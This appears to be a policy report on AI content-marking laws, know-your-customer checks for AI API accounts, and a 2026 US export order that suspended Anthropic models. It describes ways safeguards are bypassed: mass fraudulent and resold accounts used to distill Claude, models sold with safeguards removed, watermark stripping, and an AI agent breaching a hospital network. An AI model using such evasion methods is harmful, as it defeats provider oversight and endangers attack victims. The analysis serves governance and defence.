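The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the European market had until December 2 to add the marks. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that a system released on August 3 had to mark its output from the first day and that deployers got no extra time. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) notes that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer had the later deadline. The marking duty has therefore been fully in force for most of the market for only a few days.

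The maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, is a much greater threat than California's. But much of the enforcement depends on national authorities, which have been slow to organize. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be.

A voluntary code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, explains how to comply. One section covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organizations, 82 of which signed the marking section. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among these 82, while Lufthansa and Getty Images signed the labelling section. In return, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement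 more predictable for them. A 2026 Verfassungsblog article predicted that the Commission would formally approve the code, which would create a presumption that those who follow it comply with the law.

Only the signatories of the marking section have agreed to build a public detector. Other providers must make their content detectable in some way, which may not help a member of the public check a picture. The code resembles California's law in this respect. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, includes a statement in which the chairs of the working group on marking call the Californian act "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate the European rules.

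### Marking text

Text is the hardest kind of content to mark. Copying and pasting destroys any metadata, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a simple version, the software secretly divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step and nudges the model to pick from one group 60% of the time, compared with about 50% in unmarked text. A text of n words then has an expected surplus of 0.1n favored words, with a chance variation (one standard deviation) of 0.5√n. With 400 words, the surplus is 40 and the chance variation is 10, so a checker would mistake ordinary text for marked text only about once in 30,000 tries. In a 50-word comment, the surplus is only 5 and the chance variation is 3.5, which is very weak evidence of a watermark.

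Anthropic described its text watermark in August 2026, and OpenAI extended its marking to text in October. But on the day the later deadline expired, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarks at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors. As with the Sora clips of 2025, few readers may be able to use the signal in a marked text, even though a rule now requires it.

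### China and India

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025. The measures took effect on September 1, 2025, before those of California and the EU. Companies that generate images, audio, video or text must add hidden labels in the file's metadata, and visible or audible labels where the content could mislead people. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

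Chinese platforms must check content for signs of AI and label it according to what they find. If a file's metadata contains a label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader says that AI made it, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects other traces of AI, it must mark the file as suspected AI-generated content. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check how the apps label it. This lets the stores stop an app that doesn't label its output before anyone installs it.

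The "suspected" category covers content from foreign or downloaded models that add no label. California's platform rules do not cover such content. The category also means a detector's mistake can put a warning on a genuine photograph. The measures leave penalties to existing laws. Chinese regulators tend to report enforcement by counting the accounts they have punished and the posts they have removed. These counts do not give the share of AI content that carries a label, so they cannot be compared with audits of Western platforms.

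India's first draft, published in October 2025, would have required labels covering at least 10% of an image. The final rules of February 2026 require a prominent label but don't specify its size. Services that let people create realistic synthetic media must label it and embed a permanent identifier where this is technically feasible. Large social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and display a label. A platform that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. Losing that protection could cost a large platform more than California's daily penalty.

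### Links without a duty

| Link | California | EU, Article 50 | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Hidden mark and public checking tool | Machine-readable mark, including on text | Hidden and visible labels | Visible label and permanent identifier |
| Licensee that removes the mark | Restore it or stop, after notice | No separate procedure | Same duty as other generation services | Same duty as other generation services |
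| Model host or app store | No generators known not to mark (2027) | None | App stores check labelling | None |
| Platform | Keep, read and show marks (2027) | None | Read labels and flag suspected AI content | Ask, check and label |
| Person or company that publishes | None | Professional users label deepfakes and some text | Must declare AI content | Must declare on large platforms |
| Camera maker | Mark on by default (2028) | None | None | None |

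The most important gap in the EU's rules is that a European company can mark a video correctly and a social network can then delete the mark without breaching Article 50. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but that is a weaker duty than California's ban on stripping marks. Platforms may extend the system they build for California to Europe anyway, because maintaining two versions costs more than maintaining one.

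California's act does not require people to disclose that they are publishing AI content. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 9, 2026, but a person with no commercial motive can still post an AI-generated video in either state without mentioning how it was made.

### Audits since the laws began

No audit made since the Californian and European duties began shows better labelling. Indicator audited platforms in October 2025 and March 2026, so the improvement it measured between the two audits came before either law applied. Its August test of detection tools had no earlier round to compare against.

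In the largest later study, Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, scanned 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads in September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that the software judged 3,379 of the files to be AI-generated or manipulated. The ad text mentioned AI for only two of these, and none of the 971 files the company checked for origin metadata had any.

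Resemble profits from this kind of finding, and its software will have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 would be false alarms. Even then, only two of the remaining 2,700 or so would have carried a disclosure. More seriously, the study searched the advertisers' text but not the labels that Meta displays. It also couldn't establish where most of the ads had run, so nobody can tell how many the laws in New York or the EU covered. Some may not have needed a label, because the flagged files included graphic layouts and obviously artificial images. The study is good evidence that advertisers seldom volunteer the information, but it tells us little about how many broke the law.

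The deadlines appear to have prompted companies to build disclosure tools. In July 2026, Google added a setting to its advertising products for advertisers to declare AI content, and a panel that shows viewers how an ad was made. The panel appeared 24 days before the EU's deadline. The display is necessary, but its existence doesn't show how many ads carry an accurate label.

It is too early to call the laws a failure, because California's platform duty has not started and most European marking requirements took effect only this week. An auditor could compare platforms before and after their duty begins by repeating Indicator's March test in the spring of 2027 with the same mix of files. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) offers a similar baseline for image generators.

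### Objections on speech, privacy and open models

Some critics of mandatory marking consider it compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) notes that legal challenges have blocked two earlier Californian laws on election deepfakes, one requiring platforms to remove or disclose them and the other banning their distribution. The AI Transparency Act should be easier to defend, because it bans no content and its hidden mark contains only facts about a file's origin. xAI's similar compelled-speech argument against California's law on training data has so far failed in court.

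The mark can still harm people who used AI innocently. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) makes this complaint about text watermarks, and Stan (2026) gives an example in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. Anthropic's watermark flags text that Claude only proofread, which the AI Act exempts, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. A student who asked for a spelling check could therefore be accused of cheating. Defenders of watermarks have mainly answered a different complaint, that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Experts reject that claim, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. They may be right, but the student could still be accused. Detectors could reduce the problem by reporting that a match shows a model produced the wording but can't show whose ideas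 it contains.

A false mark can also discredit real evidence. The Assembly committee describes how someone could feed a genuine photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for an AI watermark. SB 1000 helps a little because providers no longer have to mark a picture that their system has barely modified, but it does not forbid them from marking it.

A mark with a time and a unique identifier could help someone trace an anonymous creator. SB 1000 generally bars the verification tool from revealing personal information without the person's express consent. It also bars providers from demanding more personal information than they strictly need before letting someone use a generator or a verification tool. These rules strongly limit what the public can learn from a mark, but the provider itself might still be able to match the identifier to an account if it keeps logs for other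 reasons.

Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told the committee that some people with conditions such as ALS speak with synthetic voices, and that a mark could present their own words as fake and reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until January 1, 2029, and providers that falsely claim the exemption face a $50,000 penalty. After that date, the hidden mark must state whether the system is assistive technology. This addresses the concern that the speech looks fake, but it discloses the speaker's disability more explicitly.

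Enforcement is hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer may never learn who has turned the mark off. SB 1000's deadline is of little use here because it applies only to identifiable licensees. California's main answer is to treat anyone who modifies and publishes a system as a provider with their own duties, and to require hosting sites to refuse systems that they know do not mark their output. A host could test each image generator's default settings before listing it, much as Chinese app stores check apps, but the law doesn't require this because it covers only hosts that "knowingly" offer such systems.

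People will keep using copies of generators they have already downloaded, whatever the hosts do, and a forger working privately faces little risk from a law aimed at public services. The duties will work best on large commercial generators, because their owners have assets to lose and anyone can test their output. To identify unmarked content from private copies, platforms have to rely on detection software and uploaders' disclosures, as China and India already require.

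## Finding out who is behind an API account

An AI provider can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but this achieves little if the customer can open another with a new email address. Banks faced the same problem and partly solved it with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. AI providers have begun to copy these checks, but without most of the laws and supervisors that make banks take them seriously.

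### How a bank does it

Suppose that an invented company, Harbor Trading, asks a US bank for an account. The bank goes through six steps.

1. **Identify.** It records the company's legal name, address and tax number.
2. **Verify.** It checks these details against an independent source, such as a company register.
3. **Find the owner.** It asks who controls the company and who owns at least 25% of it, in case Harbor Trading is a front for somebody else.
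4. **Screen.** It compares the names with sanctions lists.
5. **Monitor.** It watches for activity that doesn't fit the business, such as hundreds of cash deposits to a company that said it imported furniture.
6. **Report.** If it suspects a crime, it files a report with FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, and may not tell the customer.

A bank can't operate without a license, and government examiners regularly inspect its files. Fines can be very large. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Regulators also capped its US assets, which may have hurt more than the fine. FinCEN receives more than four million reports a year from thousands of institutions, so it can notice a customer who looks harmless at each of three banks but suspicious across all of them.

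This system gets banks to run the checks, but it is less clear how much crime it prevents. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money. A similar system for AI would probably make misuse more expensive and easier to investigate, but not keep out every determined offender.

### Which steps have an AI counterpart

| Bank's step | What AI providers do | Counterpart? |
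|---|---|---|
| Identify | Take an email address and payment details from most customers, and official details from some | Partial |
| Verify | Check photo IDs and business records for some customers | Partial |
| Find the owner | Do not ask for owners' names as a standard requirement at OpenAI or Anthropic | None |
| Screen | Check some customers for legal and other risks, but share no official list of people banned for misusing AI | Partial |
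| Monitor | Scan requests and traffic for signs of misuse | Strong |
| Report | Tell other companies and the authorities when they choose to | None, apart from child sexual abuse material |

AI providers have an advantage over banks in monitoring customers because they can read the requests themselves. A bank sees a payment's amount and recipient but usually has to guess its purpose. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts that had misused its models and that about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware. The firm points out that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, so an attacker can avoid its monitoring by using someone else's models.

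If OpenAI bans a customer for planning an attack, it has no general duty to tell a central body, and Anthropic may accept the same customer the next day. US law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material that they discover to a national clearinghouse, so a similar duty for other serious misuse would have some precedent. No public authority licenses AI providers to open accounts, inspects their account checks or fines them for careless ones, so the companies decide whom to check and how thoroughly.

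### The checks that providers built

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations to verify themselves before using its most advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected this to help OpenAI keep out developers from hostile countries, protect its models from copying and connect dangerous requests to real people.

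OpenAI's current verification process, described in its *API Organization Verification*, can check a business, a person or both. A business may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use of the model, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person has to photograph an original government ID and may also have to take a selfie. Previously, one ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (June 2026). OpenAI now allows each person to verify only one account or organization.

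An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check keeps any access they already had. This is fair to honest customers whose passport photo was blurry, but it also lets someone with a false identity keep using the products for which OpenAI doesn't require the check.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, allows it to ask for a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said this applied only to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says customers may also be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks, and that organizations may have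 to give a business registration number.

Both companies have stricter checks for security work. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in software takes the same reasoning as writing an attack on it. A provider can't always tell a defender from an attacker by reading the request, so it has to consider who is asking.

Anthropic's general models block most security work. Since October 6, 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter critical of identity checks, Avis (2026) reports that Anthropic verifies every applicant and keeps their data to watch for misuse, and that the US government helps review the top tier. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son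 Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as unfiltered access in exchange for closer surveillance.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI divided its Daybreak program into Blue and Red tiers in August. On November 5 it released a more powerful security model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A software directory's listing, TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), says that customers need Red access and a further approval to use the model. They must also make employees sign in through the company's own login system with a second proof of identity. Checking a company's papers is of little use if an outsider can sign in with an employee's password.

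These programs are the closest AI providers have come to the whole banking procedure. The provider can enforce its conditions by withdrawing something the customer values and can't easily buy elsewhere. But nobody outside the company is responsible for checking whether it applies those conditions, except perhaps in Anthropic's top tier.

### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

The most detailed public evidence on fake customers comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on the answers to imitate it.

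| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and replies that avoid censored topics |

The three figures add up to about 16.6 million exchanges, or roughly 690 per account. A busy programmer could get through that many in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have been a poor way to catch the campaigns. But usage varied a lot between accounts. Moonshot used only hundreds of them, so they must have handled thousands of exchanges each.

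Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the developers got around this by using resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic discovered the campaigns through monitoring, when it noticed similar requests from many accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then used network addresses and other data attached to the requests to identify the developers, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a strong commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, but it gives specific details about how it reached its conclusions.

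Anthropic introduced its ID checks later in the year, so the case is evidence of what happens without them. It can't prove that identity checks don't work, although it is sometimes cited as proof. Under a rule of one account per ID, a reseller with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people's IDs. Under OpenAI's older 90-day rule, one ID could verify about four organizations a year, so 5,000 people might have been enough. A large company could probably still afford this, but the cost would discourage smaller resellers, and every borrowed or forged identity would give investigators another lead.

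Asking about owners might have helped even more. If thousands of supposedly separate customers trace back to the same few people, a provider can act without waiting for suspicious requests. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most often. It also shares technical signs of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, which partly makes up for the lack of a body like FinCEN.

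Resale was still a problem in November 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials as saying that attackers could work quickly and cheaply by combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". By then OpenAI had been verifying organizations for a year and a half. The officials did not say whose models the resellers were selling, or how many attackers used resellers rather than open models, so the warning shows that resale continues but not how well any one company's checks work.

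According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, whether the attacker's account was genuine, fraudulent or resold.

Resale makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks less effective because a provider can verify the reseller and still know nothing about who is sending the requests. Banks have a similar problem when a foreign bank uses an account with them to make payments for its own customers. US law requires them to investigate the foreign bank and, in riskier cases, to find out more about who is using the account. AI providers forbid unauthorized resale in their contracts, but no law requires them to look for it.

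### The US cloud proposal of 2024

The US government came closest to requiring identity checks in cloud computing, where customers rent chips and storage. President Trump signed an order on foreign misuse of US cloud services in January 2021. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added requirements on resellers and on the training of AI models. On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed one rule to carry out parts of both orders, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology*.

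The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) follows the banking steps closely. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent chips from a US cloud provider.

1. The provider would have to establish whether the company and all its owners were American. If they were, the rule would not apply to the account.
2. Since this company is foreign, the provider would collect its name, address, payment details and network addresses, the place where it would use the service, and the names of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%.
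3. The provider would verify the company and its owners before opening the account. It would need written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close an account that it could not verify.
4. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.
5. If the company planned to resell the service, it would have to run the same checks on its own customers. A provider that knew a foreign reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

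Cloud providers would also have had to certify their programs to the department every year and state how many foreign customers they had been unable to verify. The department could have demanded a provider's written procedures within ten days and inspected companies it considered risky. Providers would have had to report foreign customers whose use of their chips could result in a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn notes that this duty would have applied when a provider was aware of a high probability of such use, so a provider could not have avoided it by deliberately not looking.

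The Commerce Department's proposal would have supplied what AI providers' voluntary checks lack: a supervisor, somebody to receive reports, a duty on resellers, and civil and criminal penalties, which are described in Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS*. The department could have exempted a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. That exemption makes sense because Anthropic discovered the distillation campaigns through its customers' behavior rather than their documents.

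But the plan was very broad. Fenwick points out that it would have covered services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors and have little to do with training AI. BIS, the Commerce bureau that also proposed the reporting rule for large models, defended the plan by noting that other industries already had similar requirements.

Public comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed much of the basis for the AI reports. He left the 2021 order in place, so the department could probably still finish the identity-check part of the rule. Cloud providers have to obey sanctions and export controls, but this rule does not currently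 require them to identify their foreign customers.

### Checking at the cloud or at the model

Even if it had been completed, the rule would probably have missed most fraudulent API accounts, because it defined cloud infrastructure as computing on which customers can run software they choose, whereas someone who sends questions to Claude through an ordinary API account is using a finished product.

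| | Cloud provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it could check | Customers who rent many chips | Customers who use the most dangerous capabilities |
| What it normally sees | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | The requests and the model's answers |
| What it could catch | Hidden training runs and large-scale use of downloaded models | Distillation and requests for help with attacks |
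| What it misses | Work on chips that the customer owns | Use of any other company's model |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* makes the case for having cloud providers check who their customers are. It argues that controlling access to rented chips is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit the amount of computing and suspend access at any time. A government can't do that with a chip that has already been delivered. The paper recommends a compute threshold that officials can adjust, so that the checks don't burden small developers.

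Such a threshold would keep the number of checks manageable. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $11 million. Few customers spend that much, and a cloud provider usually knows a lot about those who do. A model provider, by contrast, may have millions of customers who each spend a few dollars.

Identity checks by cloud providers also reach some users of open-weight models, whom the models' developers can't identify. But cloud providers usually don't inspect what their customers' software is doing, and for good reason, since many customers process medical or financial records. A provider may see only that a customer rented eight chips for a month, which could be for a cyberattack, a chatbot or a weather forecast. Smaller models can run on a user's own machine, where neither the developer nor a cloud provider can see how they are used.

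A government that could require only one kind of check should choose based on the harm that worries it most. Checks on cloud customers are better suited to secret training and evasion of chip controls, while checks on model customers are better suited to misuse of a product already on sale. The government would need both to address distillation, because Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so each company could see only part of the network.

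### Privacy, exclusion and open-weight models

Identity checks create their own security risk, because someone has to store the passports and selfies. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that mandatory know-your-customer (KYC) checks create stores of data that attract thieves. The article's main example is a November 2026 theft of data on about 1.2 million people from a company that serves Belgian recycling centers. That company wasn't running KYC checks, so the theft illustrates the risk of central databases in general more than the risk of KYC. Still, a collection of passports and selfies would be worth much more to a thief than the data stolen there.

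Anthropic limits the risk by leaving the images with Persona, an identity-checking company, and looking at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. It says it does not train models on them. This reduces the number of copies, but a company like Persona holds documents for many clients, so a single breach could affect all of them and expose facial data that users cannot change as they would a stolen password.

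Identity checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether a Russian passport made its holder ineligible wherever they lived. OpenAI accepts only physical IDs from countries and territories it supports, so a Russian who left the country in protest could be refused. It says its staff can't manually override a result or give further details about a decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Customers denied something as important as a leading AI model should at least be able to learn why and ask a person to review the decision.

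The vetted tiers for security work may also exclude volunteers who maintain open-source software. O'Shei worries that these volunteers cannot meet the conditions, while the large companies that depend on their software can. If so, attackers with other models could search the volunteers' code for flaws before the volunteers can use the best tools to fix it. A provider could reduce this problem by accepting a long public record of work on a project in place of corporate documents.

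The hardest objection to answer is that people can avoid identity checks altogether by using open-weight models. Wallstreetcn reported that when identity prompts appeared in ChatGPT in June 2026, one user suggested switching to a local model. Anyone who switches loses some quality, but an attacker also gains privacy because nobody is monitoring the requests.

Attackers who switch to freely available models may lose little in quality. Lawfare describes a test in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, was competitive with two leading US models on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi 2.5 came out in late January, about two months after one of the US models and six weeks after the other. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell models with their safeguards removed. According to Johnson, an analyst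 from the security firm CrowdStrike told a hacker conference in November that older, freely available models are becoming effective when attackers combine them with good supporting software. The analyst described an attacker who gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes the agent had broken into a healthcare organization in Argentina.

Avis argues that an identity register would not have helped with the autumn's attacks on South Korean banks. The attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool with commercial models, including Claude, and investigators found him because he had left his own files open on the internet. This is a fair point about catching him, but know-your-customer (KYC) checks can also deny access. Anthropic's checks might have kept him from using Claude, though he could still have combined the hacking tool with an open model.

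The case for identity checks is strongest for capabilities that open models don't yet have. Restricting access to them gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent model, even if the advantage lasts only a few months. The case is weakest for ordinary chat and coding, where a provider would have to collect millions of passports to inconvenience a small number of people who have alternatives.

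Tiered identity checks would suit API accounts. A customer with ordinary needs would give an email address and a means of payment. One who ran many accounts or resold access would have to prove who they were and who owned the business. A customer who wanted help with attacks on software would have to provide the same proof and accept close monitoring. The provider should delete identity documents once it no longer needs them, and explain why it refuses access. If a legislature made these checks compulsory, it would also need to name a body to receive reports of serious misuse. Otherwise, people banned by one provider could keep moving to the next.

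### Whether SB 1000 forbids identity checks

California's SB 1000 limits providers of AI generators and verification tools to the personal information they strictly need, which at first seems to conflict with know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

The conflict doesn't extend to text models, because the act covers only images, video and audio. A provider can still ask for a passport before it lifts a text model's blocks on security work. The difficult cases are general products such as ChatGPT, which produce both text and images through one account. If the provider required ID for every account, the rule would also apply to people who only want to make an image for something like a birthday card.

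Whether a provider can justify asking a customer for a passport depends on what the information has to be necessary for. If it only has to be necessary to deliver an image, the provider could hardly ever justify asking. If preventing fraud and obeying other laws count too, it could justify asking a customer who appeared to run hundreds of accounts. Tiered checks would be easier to defend under either reading, because the provider could give a reason for each request. An ordinary login may be enough to prevent abuse of verification tools. Avis reports that Google's public watermark detector requires only a sign-in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and limits how many files each person can check in a day.

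A legislature that wanted compulsory KYC for image generators could remove the doubt by listing what information a provider may collect and when it may ask for it. Until then, providers have good reason to leave most of their users unverified. This protects privacy, but providers then can't reliably sort those users by nationality, which the US government required Anthropic to do in June 2026.

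## The June 2026 order that Anthropic could not apply to foreign users alone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from both models, and by that night nobody could use either.

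The times for the first day's events come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied on unnamed officials and a source at the company.

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model |
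| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | A second letter lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The 90-minute deadline came with the phone call. The letter set no deadline because it took effect at once.

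### Why access inside the country can count as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A chip seller can obey one the same day, because the buyer's name and address are on the order. The letter to Anthropic named no buyers. It required a license before the company could export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

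Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

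Somebody in Texas can receive an export under the *deemed export* rule. If a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's country, because the engineer can carry the knowledge home. The rule covers only disclosures to a "foreign person", a term that excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders). It therefore applies to an engineer on a temporary work visa but not to a colleague of the same nationality with a green card.

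The deemed export rule applies when a company "releases" technology or source code, and it is doubtful that a model releases either by answering a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, including in three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 that Mayer Brown cites. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

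The department's best reply is probably that a foreign rival could copy the model through distillation. But the Harvard essay notes that the deemed export rule exempts object code, the form of a program a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face and offers the government another argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers more strongly than it would support denying a foreign student help with an essay.

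### What blocking only foreign users would have required

Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). To keep serving Americans, it would have needed at least three things.

1. **Proof of each person's status.** A driver's license would not do, because foreigners can hold one. A US passport would, but many citizens don't have one. A foreign passport would settle nothing without evidence of whether its holder had a green card.
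2. **A way to pass that proof along.** Many people reach Claude through an employer, an app or a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Anthropic may see only the business's account, so the business would have had to check its own users and attach a trustworthy statement of status to each request.
3. **A block on each session.** The service would have had to confirm that the person using it was the one who had passed the check, and refuse everyone else.

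The first would have been a huge job. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them had submitted documents and software had settled 99% of the cases, staff would still have had to review a million. At ten minutes each, that is about 167,000 hours, or a week's work for more than 4,000 people.

The second would have needed the cooperation of thousands of other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that the restriction could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes data to the models. For example, an agent might run on a server in Virginia and leave its results for a team that includes two Canadians. Someone would have had to decide whether that was a transfer to a foreign person, and then build software to detect such cases.

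Blocking access was the easiest part. When a safety filter stops a request to the relaunched Fable 5, the service sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have done much the same with requests from unverified users if it had known who they were.

The company could not have relied on the account's country or the payment card instead, because these show where an account is registered and which bank issued the card, not the user's citizenship.

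| User | What Anthropic could see | Position under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa in Texas | US address, card and connection | Barred |
| Indian citizen with a green card in Ohio | US address, card and connection | Allowed |
| German in Berlin on a US employer's account | US address and card, perhaps a US connection | Barred |
| American on a trip to France | US address and card, French connection | Unclear |

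Anthropic could not tell the Canadian from the Indian, but the letter applied to them differently. The American is a hard case because Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, while the letter also covered exports to any destination. If an answer from Fable 5 counts as an export, the letter covered sending one to France, no matter who read it. Anthropic would then have needed to check users' location as well as their status, and users can disguise their location with a virtual private network.

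Blocking foreign connections and payment cards would still have excluded most foreign users and kept most Americans online. An ordinary business might have accepted that compromise, but the letter made no allowance for honest mistakes and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. With a filter that was 95% accurate, Anthropic would have repeatedly violated the order while the government was already watching, so it could be sure of complying only by turning both models off.

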